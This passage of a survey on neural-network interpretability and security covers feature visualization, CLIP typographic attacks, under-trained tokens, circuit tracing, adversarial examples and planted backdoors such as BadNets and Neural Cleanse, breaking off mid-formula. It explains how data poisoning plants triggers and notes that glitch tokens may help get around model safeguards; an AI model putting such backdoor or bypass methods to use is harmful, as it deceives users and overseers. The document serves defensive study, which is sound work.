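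All these shortcuts test a circuit on a limited set of inputs. To prove that a circuit matches the network over a range of inputs, the analyst must solve the kind of verification problem that Katz and colleagues proved hard, possibly once for every unit she tries to remove. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees, which may well be feasible for small networks. The analyst would still have to choose the range, and if she fixed t at 0, a correct proof would leave out h₃.

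## Observation: what researchers found inside released models

The theorems don't settle how much an analyst can learn from a released model that nobody has tried to make unreadable. Researchers have looked inside many such models and found real weaknesses in several. Because ordinary testing usually takes less effort, a security team needs to know whether researchers discovered each weakness by looking inside the model or only explained one that testing would have shown.

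### Feature visualization

Feature visualization holds a trained network's weights fixed and changes the input until it strongly activates a chosen unit. The researcher starts from random noise, calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the unit's activation, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats the last two steps many times.

The procedure works on the sabotaged alarm too. Before its ReLU, the unit h₃ computes x₁ − x₂ + t − 1, which is −0.5 when all three inputs start at 0.5. Raising x₁ or t increases the sum and raising x₂ reduces it, so each step moves x₁ and t up by 0.1 and x₂ down by 0.1. After five steps the inputs reach the trigger, x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and t = 1. The search has to use the sum before the ReLU because when the unit is off, its output stays at zero under small changes to the inputs. The search also has to target h₃, and a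 real network has thousands of units to choose from.

With images, plain optimization tends to produce static-like patterns that activate the unit but mean nothing to a person. Researchers therefore add regularization, which penalizes or blocks such patterns. One common form shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at each step, which favors patterns that still activate the unit after these changes. This makes the images easier to interpret, but it could also erase a trigger that depends on a few exact pixels. Researchers usually check the result against real images that activate the same unit.

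### A baseball that turns a whale into a shark

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) used feature visualization to map a whole layer of InceptionV1. The researchers ran a million training images through the network and recorded the activations at one random position in each. A program then placed similar sets of activations near each other on a flat map. The researchers divided the map into cells, averaged the activations in each cell and made a picture of each average.

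They also estimated which category each cell supports, by multiplying each of its activations by the rate at which the category's score changes with that activation. In the alarm, when both sensors fire, h₂ has an activation of 1 and the output changes by −2 per unit of h₂, so h₂ contributes −2.

Carter and colleagues found unexpected associations by comparing pairs of similar categories. Among the cells that favored "great white shark" over "grey whale", one looked like the red stitching on a baseball. The network apparently used the same detector for stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When the researchers pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's answer changed to "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed it to "baseball". A cell that favored "scuba diver" over "snorkel" resembled part of a steam locomotive, probably because the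 network was using its locomotive detectors to recognize air tanks.

They then tested ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 images. The patches changed the answer to the intended category about 40% of the time, or half the time when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each image. They compared each patch with random noise to check that it did more than cover the original object.

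This is the clearest case in which researchers looked inside the model first. Carter and colleagues state that the atlas revealed these patches before they knew to look for them, and a standard accuracy test would be unlikely to include whales next to baseballs. But a tester who pasted a picture from every category onto a few whales would probably have found the baseball too. Carter and colleagues concede that adversarial patches, which an optimizer designs without any human understanding of the network, work far more reliably. Unlike the optimizer, the atlas gives a reason for the failure.

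An atlas takes between several minutes and several hours to compute, so computing time is a smaller problem than limited coverage. The atlas shows only activations that occur in the sampled images, so it has no cell for an attacker's trigger if none of those images contain it. If only a few do, their activations could be lost in a cell's average. Analysts also can't usefully compare atlases of two slightly different models, so they could not use them to find out what someone changed in a downloaded copy.

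### CLIP and the written word

OpenAI trained CLIP, which it announced in 2021, on pairs of images and captions from the internet. Users can classify pictures with it by writing the categories in plain English. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the part of CLIP that processes images, using feature visualization and the images that activated each neuron most strongly. They found neurons that respond to one idea in several forms. For example, a Spider-Man neuron responds to photographs and drawings of the costumed hero and to the written word "spider".

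A neuron that responds to both an object and its name suggests an attack, which is to write the name of one object on another. In the automated version, a program printed the same text at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 test images. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* gives these results for one CLIP model:

| Intended wrong answer | Text added | How the researchers found the text | Success rate |
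|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | Inspecting neurons | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | Trying category names | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | Inspecting neurons | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | three dollar signs | Inspecting neurons | 36.4% |

The most successful attacks had a 97 percent success rate and changed about 7 percent of the pixels. Handwritten labels on real objects also often worked, so an attacker can use a pen and doesn't need access to the weights.

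According to the article's contributions statement, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first observed that it was learning to read, and he proposed the attacks once the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images. It is unclear from the statement whether that discovery came from studying neurons or outputs. Ordinary testing could have exposed the weakness, since the brute-force search through category names found "rifle", "pizza", "iPod" and several others without inspecting neurons. Inspecting neurons did widen the list of attacks to include "meow", which the search would have missed because it is not a category name.

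Goh and colleagues judged 76 percent of a sample of 50 neurons interpretable, with a margin of error of 12 percentage points. Another 18 percent responded to several unrelated things, and 6 percent remained unexplained. Even a complete list of neurons would not have accounted for everything the model could do. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary of the same research, reports that CLIP could often recognize photographs taken in San Francisco, although the researchers found no San Francisco neuron and no simple combination of neurons that explained this.

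CLIP models were still vulnerable four years later, when Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, used an internal analysis to repair them. They worked on versions of CLIP built as transformers, in which components called attention heads move information between positions. A head assigns each position a weight that determines how much it takes from there. The researchers added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and calculated, for each head, what share of its attention to the image fell on the text:

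score = sum over all images of (attention to the patches with text / attention to all patches)

A few heads, all in the second half of the model, scored far above the rest. Probes also could read the added word from the model's activations only in the later layers. Hufe and colleagues then went down the ranking and switched off each head whose removal raised accuracy on the attacked images, stopping before accuracy on ordinary images fell by one percentage point. They switched off at most 10.1 percent of the heads in any model, and accuracy on one set of attacked images rose by up to 22 percentage points.

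The repair removes much of CLIP's ability to read, so it suits a model that diagnoses skin lesions but not one that sorts scanned documents. Hufe and colleagues claim that the method scales seamlessly to models with billions of weights. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) disputes this, describing the search as increasingly noisy in deeper models, though the paper also promotes a rival method. Either way, the CLIP work shows that internal analysis can help even with a known flaw, because it can locate what needs changing.

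### Tokens that a language model never learned

An analyst can sometimes find a flaw from a model's weights without working out any of its computation. A language model's tokenizer divides text into tokens before the model processes it. Developers usually build the tokenizer separately, often from different data, so its vocabulary may contain tokens that hardly ever occur in the model's own training text. The best-known example is SolidGoldMagikarp. Such tokens can cause garbled or invented output when they appear in a prompt, and attackers may be able to use them to get around a model's safeguards.

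Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, looked for these tokens in the embedding matrix, which holds a list of numbers for each token. Many training procedures shrink all weights slightly at every step. Tokens that occur in the text also receive updates that keep their numbers useful, but the numbers for a token that never occurs shrink toward zero. An analyst can therefore rank tokens by the length (Euclidean norm) of their lists. The list (0.3, −0.4) has length 0.5, while (0.003, −0.004) has length 0.005, which suggests that its token never occurred in the text.

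This doesn't work for models that use one matrix for both input and output. For these, Land and Bartolo averaged the lists of tokens they already knew to be unused, giving a reference u, and measured how far each token's list a points away from it:

distance = 1 − (a · u) / (‖a‖ ‖u‖)

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles, so a small distance is suspicious.

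Researchers tested the most suspicious 2 percent of each vocabulary with prompts that should make the model repeat the token. They counted a token as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1 percent on every prompt.

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | 993 | 14 |
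| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |
| Command R+ | 255,029 | 5,012 | 75 |
| Jamba v0.1 | 65,536 | 1,280 | 6 |

A larger vocabulary raises the number of under-trained tokens, and so does a mismatch between the tokenizer's training data and the model's. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer and has 200 confirmed under-trained tokens, while Pythia, whose tokenizer was trained on the same kind of data as the model, has 14. For Qwen1.5 32B, more than four in five tested tokens were confirmed as under-trained, so testing only the 2 percent of tokens ranked most suspect probably missed many more.

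Land and Bartolo checked the cutoff on OLMo, a model with public training data. They ran the repetition test on all 49,575 eligible tokens and confirmed 191. The 993 tokens ranked most suspicious from the weights included 175 of these, or 92 percent. Ordinary testing could therefore have found all 191 without the weights, but it would have taken about 50 times as many tests. A tester who typed normal sentences would hardly ever have come across them.

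This method comes closer to complete coverage than the others because the analyst can score every entry in a model's vocabulary, but it covers only one kind of flaw. Google's Gemma team fixed a fault in how its tokenizer handled web-page tags after Land and Bartolo reported it. Some findings also applied to models whose weights are secret. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many tokens that the researchers had identified in open models with the same tokenizer.

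### Tracing circuits, and what it costs

An analyst can follow the weights backward from an output to learn how a network uses a unit, which a description of the unit does not explain. Cammarata and colleagues did this for curve detection in InceptionV1. They needed two long articles, one on the units and one on the weights, to cover a single family of detectors in a network that distinguishes 1,000 categories.

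Weights alone are less informative in a transformer, because each attention head takes information from positions that depend on the input. Researchers therefore run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copy one activation from the first run into the second, and see whether the output changes. This technique is often called activation patching.

In the alarm, the reading x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 gives an output of 1 when t is 0 and 0 when t is 1. The activations of h₁ and h₂ are the same in both runs, so copying them changes nothing. Copying h₃ from the run with t = 0 into the run with t = 1 makes the alarm sound, which identifies h₃ as the cause. The method is quick and convincing here, but the analyst needed the triggered input to start.

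In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced a much larger circuit this way in GPT-2 small, a language model released in 2019. They studied prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, and they sorted those 26 into seven classes. Some heads promote the right name and others suppress the wrong one. They tested whether the circuit reproduces the behavior (faithfulness), whether it leaves out anything the model uses (completeness) and whether it includes anything unnecessary (minimality). The results supported their account but revealed gaps in it.

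*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) explained how GPT-2 small, a small language model, chooses the name that completes one type of sentence. The researchers believed it was the largest attempt at the time to reverse-engineer a language model's behavior end to end. It found no security flaw. GPT-2 small gets the name wrong in about one prompt in five, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), but anyone can learn that by running the prompts and counting the errors.

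### Having one model describe another

Labeling neurons by hand is far too slow for models with millions of them. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* automated the labeling, using GPT-4 to write a short description of every neuron in a version of GPT-2. According to The Decoder, GPT-4 then used each description to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to a piece of text, and a program scored the description by comparing the prediction with the real activations.

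The program covered all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 descriptions, about a third of 1 percent, scored at least 0.8, and most of the neurons they described were not very interesting. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly and that the method did worse on larger models. The method also needed a lot of computation.

Even a high score is weak evidence for security purposes. If a neuron responds to film titles and also to one secret phrase, the description "film titles" will score almost perfectly on ordinary text. OpenAI warned that high-scoring descriptions could fail badly on unusual text because they only describe a correlation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined the same set of descriptions and found high error rates even among those GPT-4 was most confident about. It also found that changing the neurons had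 little or no effect on how the model used the concepts they supposedly represented.

### Attribution graphs

By 2025, researchers at Anthropic could trace a computation in a commercial language model without first choosing a pair of contrasting prompts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. It has four main steps:

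1. Train a second network, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the model's ordinary neurons with a larger set of features, of which only a few are active at a time. This one had 30 million features.
2. Run a prompt. Keep the model's attention weights as they are, and add an error term for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. Draw the contributions as a graph, remove the weak ones, and group related features by hand.
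4. Suppress or swap groups of features in the original model to see whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, it answered Sacramento. The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

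The method can also help explain failures. Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to decline questions by default, a tendency that features for familiar names suppress. Lindsey and colleagues found some evidence that the model invented one answer because a researcher's name activated these features, even though the model lacked information about the researcher's papers. The graph offers a quite specific explanation of a known kind of failure, but a user who checked the answer would have noticed the error without it.

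Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they believe they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A trained person can sometimes spot the main mechanism in a readable graph in under ten minutes, but only after someone has trained the 30 million features.

Fixing the attention weights is a serious limitation for security work because a graph can show what information a head passed on but not why the head took it from that position. The circuit in GPT-2 small and the heads behind CLIP's misreadings both depend on how heads select the positions they take information from.

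The technique soon spread beyond Anthropic. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a public service to draw graphs for Google's open model Gemma-2-2B, with about 2.5 million features. *ADAG* (2026) notes that other researchers found very similar steps for the state-capital question in Llama 3.1 8B, but that both they and the Anthropic team interpreted their graphs by hand. It proposes software to do the grouping and labeling, which would save labor but cannot recover anything the features failed to capture.

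### Why finding nothing proves little

A single example can prove that a flaw exists. Anyone with InceptionV1 can paste a baseball onto a photo of a whale and check the model's label, and the result stands even if the explanation about teeth and stitching is wrong. To prove that no flaw remains, an analyst would need to account for every part of the network, describe each part correctly even for inputs she has never seen, and understand how the parts interact. None of these studies came close. Carter and colleagues examined only a sample of activations, Goh and colleagues could not find a neuron for San Francisco, and Wang and colleagues covered one sentence pattern.

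A clean result is weak evidence of safety when a search misses most flaws. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous flaw, and a search finds it a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. Among 1,000 models, 100 have the flaw and the search catches 25. Of the 975 models that pass, 75 are dangerous, or 7.7 percent, compared with 10 percent before the search. If the search caught 95 percent of flaws, about 0.6 percent of the models that pass would be dangerous.

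Nobody knows the detection rate for any of these methods, since researchers publish the cases that worked and cannot count the flaws they missed. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies existence proofs and a biased sample. They expect that failing to find problems would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe. Measuring a detection rate requires planting flaws in a model so that they are known in advance.

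## Controlled experiments on why small input changes fool a network

In a controlled experiment, researchers train networks themselves instead of studying a released model, so they can change one thing at a time, such as the training data or the width of a layer, and see whether a flaw grows or disappears. Adversarial examples suit this approach because anyone can produce thousands of them from an ordinary network. If researchers knew what caused the flaw, defenders might be able to remove the cause instead of responding to each new attack.

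The work began with a preprint of December 2013 that appeared at a conference the next year. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r to an image x that makes a classifier f give a chosen wrong label l:

minimize ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

The exact problem is hard, so they used a standard optimizer to find an approximate solution. For every network and image they tried, it found a barely visible change that fooled the network. They altered randomly chosen pictures so that AlexNet, an image classifier, labeled all of them "ostrich". Random noise does far less damage. On handwritten digits, the network still got 51 percent right under noise that made the images hardly readable, but none right under targeted changes about a sixteenth as large.

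Szegedy and colleagues also tested whether these images fool other networks. They trained networks A and B on the same 30,000 digits but gave them different layer sizes. They gave network C the same layout as A but trained it on another 30,000 digits. Then they altered test images to fool A and showed them to all three networks. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

| Change to the images | A | B | C |
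|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools A | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Same change, enlarged by more than half | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise as large as the enlarged change | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

An attacker can train her own network, find small input changes that fool it, and try them on a model whose weights she has never seen. Keeping the weights secret therefore offers limited protection.

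The paper also examined what single units mean. The researchers collected the images that activated one unit most strongly and found that they usually had something in common, such as a diagonal stroke. They then did the same for random combinations of units and found themes that looked just as clear. They judged this by eye, but it is still a serious reason to doubt labels based on a unit's top images, because the same method would produce a plausible label for a random combination of units. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 have better evidence behind them, since Cammarata and colleagues also checked the weights.

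### Many small changes that add up

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might lie in extremely rare pockets scattered among ordinary images, much as rational numbers lie among the real numbers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler explanation that does not rely on such pockets.

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs and each weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker raises every input with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every other input by 0.01. Each change raises the score by only 0.001, but together they raise it by 10. In general, shifting n inputs by ε in this way raises the score by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would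 cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.1.

Deep networks are not linear, but researchers build them from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that an attack designed for a linear model should therefore work on a deep network too. Their fast gradient sign method calculates how the network's error J changes with each input and shifts every input by ε in the direction that increases it:

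change = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

The fast gradient sign method alters an image with a single calculation instead of a long search. When it changes each pixel by up to ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, people can still read the digits, but the error rate of a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s rose from 1.6 to 99 percent. A deeper network misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent.

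When the researchers gradually increased ε, the size of the change to the input, for one image, the network's scores changed in nearly straight lines and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range. This fits the linear explanation much better than the idea that errors occur in small, isolated pockets. The linear explanation also helps explain why the same image fools several networks, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar weights. When the deep network and a simple linear one both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6 percent of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis does not account for all the shared mistakes. It also does not explain why training produces weights that respond to patterns people don't notice.

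### Useful patterns that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that the patterns exploited by small input changes are in the data and help with the task. They use "feature" for any function f of the input, whether or not a network represents it. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input.

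Suppose a faint texture measures 0.1 in every picture of a cat and −0.1 in every picture of a dog. The texture predicts the label perfectly, but an attacker who can shift it by 0.2 can give a cat picture the value for a dog, or the reverse. If ear shape measures 5 for cats and −5 for dogs, the same shift hardly matters. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor using ear shape over texture.

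To test this, the researchers built a training set in which only such fragile patterns pointed to the right label:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. They altered each training image slightly until this classifier put it in a different category, so that a picture of a dog might now count as a cat.
3. They relabeled the image with the new category. To a person, the whole set looks mislabeled.
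4. They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled ones.

They chose the new category in two ways, at random or by a fixed rule that sends, say, every dog to "cat". The accuracy on ordinary test images was:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Relabeled at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
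| Relabeled by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so guessing would give 10 percent accuracy. The fixed rule is the harder test because a classifier that learned the visible shapes from that set would call real dogs cats and do worse than guessing. The classifier trained on that set scored 43.7 percent, which must come from what the attack added. In the random version, a little information about the visible shapes can leak into the new labels, but a follow-up analysis that Ilyas and colleagues cite attributes only a small amount of accuracy to this.

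The experiment is strong evidence that adversarial changes can contain real information about the categories, but it does not show that all of them do. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that exploit quirks of one classifier rather than patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, and report that they do not transfer to other networks and that a classifier trained on them learns nothing useful. Both results fit the view that attacks transfer when networks have learned the same fragile patterns. In a further test with five network designs, transferred attacks most often fooled the designs that learned most from the relabeled images.

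Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations of a network that relies on these patterns cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model, which is a problem for reverse engineering.

### Five features in two dimensions

The third explanation looks for the cause in the way a network stores what it has learned. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. Because they invented the features, they could see exactly how each network stored them. For a list x, weights W and biases b, the network computes:

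h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

How the network stores five features in the two numbers of h depends on how often each feature is present. When all the features are usually present, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and ignores the rest. When each is absent 90 percent of the time, it stores all five in superposition, as arrows pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

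Each feature is an arrow of length 1, and the features are labeled A to E in order around the pentagon. Neighboring arrows are 72 degrees apart, and cos 72° = 0.31, so each feature produces a false signal of 0.31 for both of its neighbors. For the other two features, at 144 degrees, the false signal is −0.81. If only A is present, at strength 1, the five sums are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A bias of −0.31 followed by a ReLU removes all the false signals and leaves A at 0.69.

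The scheme fails when certain features occur together. If B and E are both present at strength 1, the sum for A is 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, and those for B and E are only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. After the bias, the network's output indicates A, which is absent, and misses both B and E. This adds little to the training loss, because two independent features that are each present in a tenth of inputs occur together in only one input in a hundred, but an attacker can choose such combinations.

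Small changes add up here, as they do in a linear model. Without superposition, changing each feature by 0.1 moves the sum for A by 0.1. In the pentagon, an attacker who picks the right sign for each change moves the sum by 0.1 × (1 + 0.31 + 0.81 + 0.81 + 0.31), or 0.32.

Elhage and colleagues measured how superposition affects vulnerability to adversarial examples in larger toy networks, limiting attacks to a tenth the size of the average input. As superposition formed, vulnerability rose to more than three times the level in a network without it, closely following the number of features stored per dimension. The researchers hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice and noted that there are good explanations that don't involve it.

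### Testing the superposition account

The toy result has a weakness, because the researchers created more superposition by making the features rarer, which also changed the data on which they measured the attacks. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, therefore also tested the reverse, whether making networks less vulnerable reduces superposition. They used adversarial training, which mixes clean and attacked inputs, on toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units. For the same data, these networks were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension. In the networks they compared, interference between features was about half as strong after adversarial training.

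Nobody can count the true features of a real classifier, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly in ResNet18, an 18-layer image network. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations more accurately in versions of ResNet18 that had received stronger adversarial training. Gorton and Lewis interpret the lower error as less superposition because they could think of no other cause, which is a fairly weak reason. They also have no way to change superposition directly in a real network and see whether its vulnerability changes too.

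Some of Gorton and Lewis's results fit this account poorly. In the toy networks, vulnerability dropped at the point where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, even though these networks had more features per dimension than networks without superposition. Adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number. In ResNet18, a strong multi-step attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as the account predicts, but the fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128.

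Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a cleaner toy task. Each input lists the evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence in total. The network has to pass this list through a layer whose width varied between experiments. The experimenters can recompute the right answer after any change to the input, so they can tell whether an attack fooled the network or changed the correct class. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts at each attack size produced no adversarial examples, but attacks succeeded when it was narrower. The task contains no fragile patterns of the kind Ilyas and colleagues describe, so superposition can evidently cause adversarial examples without them.

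The researchers also derived a formula for the most effective attack, and the attacks they found by search pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is unsurprising because the toy network is linear and the formula gives the direction of steepest increase, which the search also follows. Their result on transfer is more informative. When the data forced separately trained networks to arrange their features in the same way, 98 percent of attacks transferred, compared with 5 percent when each network could arrange them freely.

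They then tried image classifiers. An attack that turns a truck into a car also raises or lowers the scores of unrelated classes such as ship and horse. Stevinson and colleagues predicted these side effects from the weights of the last layer alone and compared them with the measured ones. On CIFAR-10, the prediction worked well only when the layer before the output was very narrow:

| Width of the narrow layer | Correlation with the prediction | Accuracy on ordinary images |
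|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 58.7% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 79.0% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.3% |

At a width of 10, attacks still succeeded but hardly followed the predicted pattern, so interference in that layer probably explains little about them. Few people would deploy the network with a width of 2. The trend was milder on CIFAR-100, where the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.34 while accuracy stayed between 66 and 70 percent. Strong weight decay, a common setting that shrinks weights during training, can also make a wide layer behave like a narrow one. It reduced a layer of 384 numbers to about six effective dimensions, and the correlation rose to 0.79.

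Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, but not that it is necessary. Their claim seems right to me for the toy networks.

Their experiments support that modest claim. Neither they nor Gorton and Lewis could measure how much of a full-sized classifier's vulnerability superposition causes.

### What defenders gained

The linear explanation did lead to a practical defense. Szegedy and colleagues had already trained a small network on its own adversarial examples, but their slow search made this hard to do on a larger scale. The fast gradient sign method made adversarial training cheap. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the error on each ordinary digit and the error on its attacked version:

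0.5 · J(x) + 0.5 · J(x + change)

Training on attacked digits reduced the error rate on such digits from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Training with random noise of the same size as the attack's changes left the error rate between 86 and 90 percent, and an ensemble of twelve networks misclassified 91.1 percent of attacked digits.

The 17.9 percent figure probably makes the defense look stronger than it is, because it comes from the same one-step attack that the researchers used in training. Projected gradient descent is a stronger attack that repeats the step many times, trimming the total change back to the permitted size after each one. Even a strong search can fail when the network is vulnerable. In their toy networks, Elhage and colleagues found that gradient searches struggled because most ReLUs were off, which left the search with no direction to follow. Attacks calculated directly from the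 weights worked better. A defender who had tried only the search would have overestimated the network's robustness, which is one reason to want a formal proof when the network is small enough.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether cleaning the data could replace adversarial training. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to the training image. The new image should then contain mainly the patterns that the robust network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with some resistance to attack, which supports their explanation. But *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reports that a network trained this way classified only 2.0 percent of images correctly under attack, compared with 61.6 percent for adversarial training. Building the cleaned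 data also requires an adversarially trained network.

The superposition account has not yet led to a defense of its own in these experiments. Widening the layer eliminated adversarial examples in the toy task, but Gorton and Lewis know of no way to control superposition in a real network. Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition completely from their toy networks only by training against attacks 80 percent as large as the input. The account does suggest why more robust networks tend to be less accurate, since a network without superposition can store fewer features. In the 2014 digit experiment, however, adversarial training slightly improved accuracy on ordinary images.

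Gorton and Lewis describe adversarial training as still the dominant defense in 2025. In one comparison from January 2026, an adversarially trained network classified 61.6 percent of images correctly under attack, which is not a record. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 8/255, or about 3 percent of its range, so the score doesn't measure resistance to larger changes, such as the baseball that Carter and colleagues pasted next to a whale.

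Adversarial training may also make a network easier to interpret. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that it made the weights of their digit classifier more localized and interpretable, and the lower reconstruction error in ResNet18 also suggests this. This could help an organization that trains its own models or can require adversarial training of a vendor. An analyst who downloads a finished model benefits only if its maker used adversarial training.

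## Controlled experiments: finding backdoors planted in image classifiers

Adversarial training gives little protection against backdoors. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) point out in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that even a one-pixel trigger falls outside the range of changes that such training covers. Defenders therefore need other ways to find or remove backdoors. Researchers can count each method's hits and false alarms by planting backdoors themselves.

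### A planted flaw with a known answer

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg created a test case that many later defenders used. They trained ordinary networks on data that included poisoned images, which were copies of training images with a trigger added and the label changed to one the attacker chose.

For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner, which is otherwise always dark. Gu and colleagues used the single pixel in all 90 attacks that turn one digit into another. The networks classified at least 99.91 percent of triggered test images as the attacker intended. On ordinary digits, their error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a clean network, and sometimes below it, so a buyer who measured only accuracy would have had no reason to reject them.

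The researchers then tested US traffic signs, using a yellow square, a bomb or a flower as the trigger, each about the size of a Post-it note. The three backdoored networks classified between 90 and 94 percent of the marked stop signs as speed limit signs. Their average accuracy on ordinary signs was between 87.1 and 90.2 percent, compared with 90.0 percent for a network without a backdoor. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, a backdoored network labeled the picture a speed limit sign with 95 percent confidence. In another version of the attack, the trigger caused random wrong answers, and accuracy on marked signs was 1.3 percent. The network without a backdoor still classified 82 percent of the marked signs correctly, so the sticker alone explains little of the drop.

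Gu and colleagues also found three groups of neurons in the sign network that became active only when the sticker was present. These neurons still responded to the sticker after the researchers retrained part of the network on Swedish signs, and the sticker lowered the retrained network's accuracy from 74.9 to 61.6 percent. But they found the neurons by comparing pictures with and without the sticker, which a buyer cannot do without knowing the trigger.

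A defender's options depend on what she has access to. An organization that trains its own network on pictures from outsiders can search those pictures for poisoned examples with activation clustering or spectral signatures. A buyer who has only the finished network and some clean images can search for a trigger with Neural Cleanse, stimulate neurons with ABS or remove suspicious neurons by fine-pruning. Weight analysis, which several TrojAI teams used on large collections of models, needs no images.

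### Searching for the trigger

In 2019 Wang, Yao and colleagues proposed trigger inversion in *Neural Cleanse*, a way to reconstruct a trigger without having seen it. They reasoned that making a network classify every picture as a speed limit sign normally requires changing a large part of each picture, but if the network has a backdoor for that class, changing the few pixels of the trigger is enough. The defender can therefore calculate, for each class, the smallest patch that makes the network assign all pictures to that class, and look for a class with an unusually small patch.

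The patch has two parts. The pattern Δ gives the color of each pixel, and the mask m gives a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the pattern covers that pixel. A picture x becomes:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

If a pixel has brightness 0.2 and the pattern has 1.0 there, a mask value of 0 leaves the pixel at 0.2, a value of 0.5 gives 0.6 and a value of 1 gives 1.0. Prior attacks used only masks of 0 and 1, but the values in between let an optimizer adjust the mask gradually. For a suspected class y, the optimizer looks for the mask and pattern that

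minimize ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

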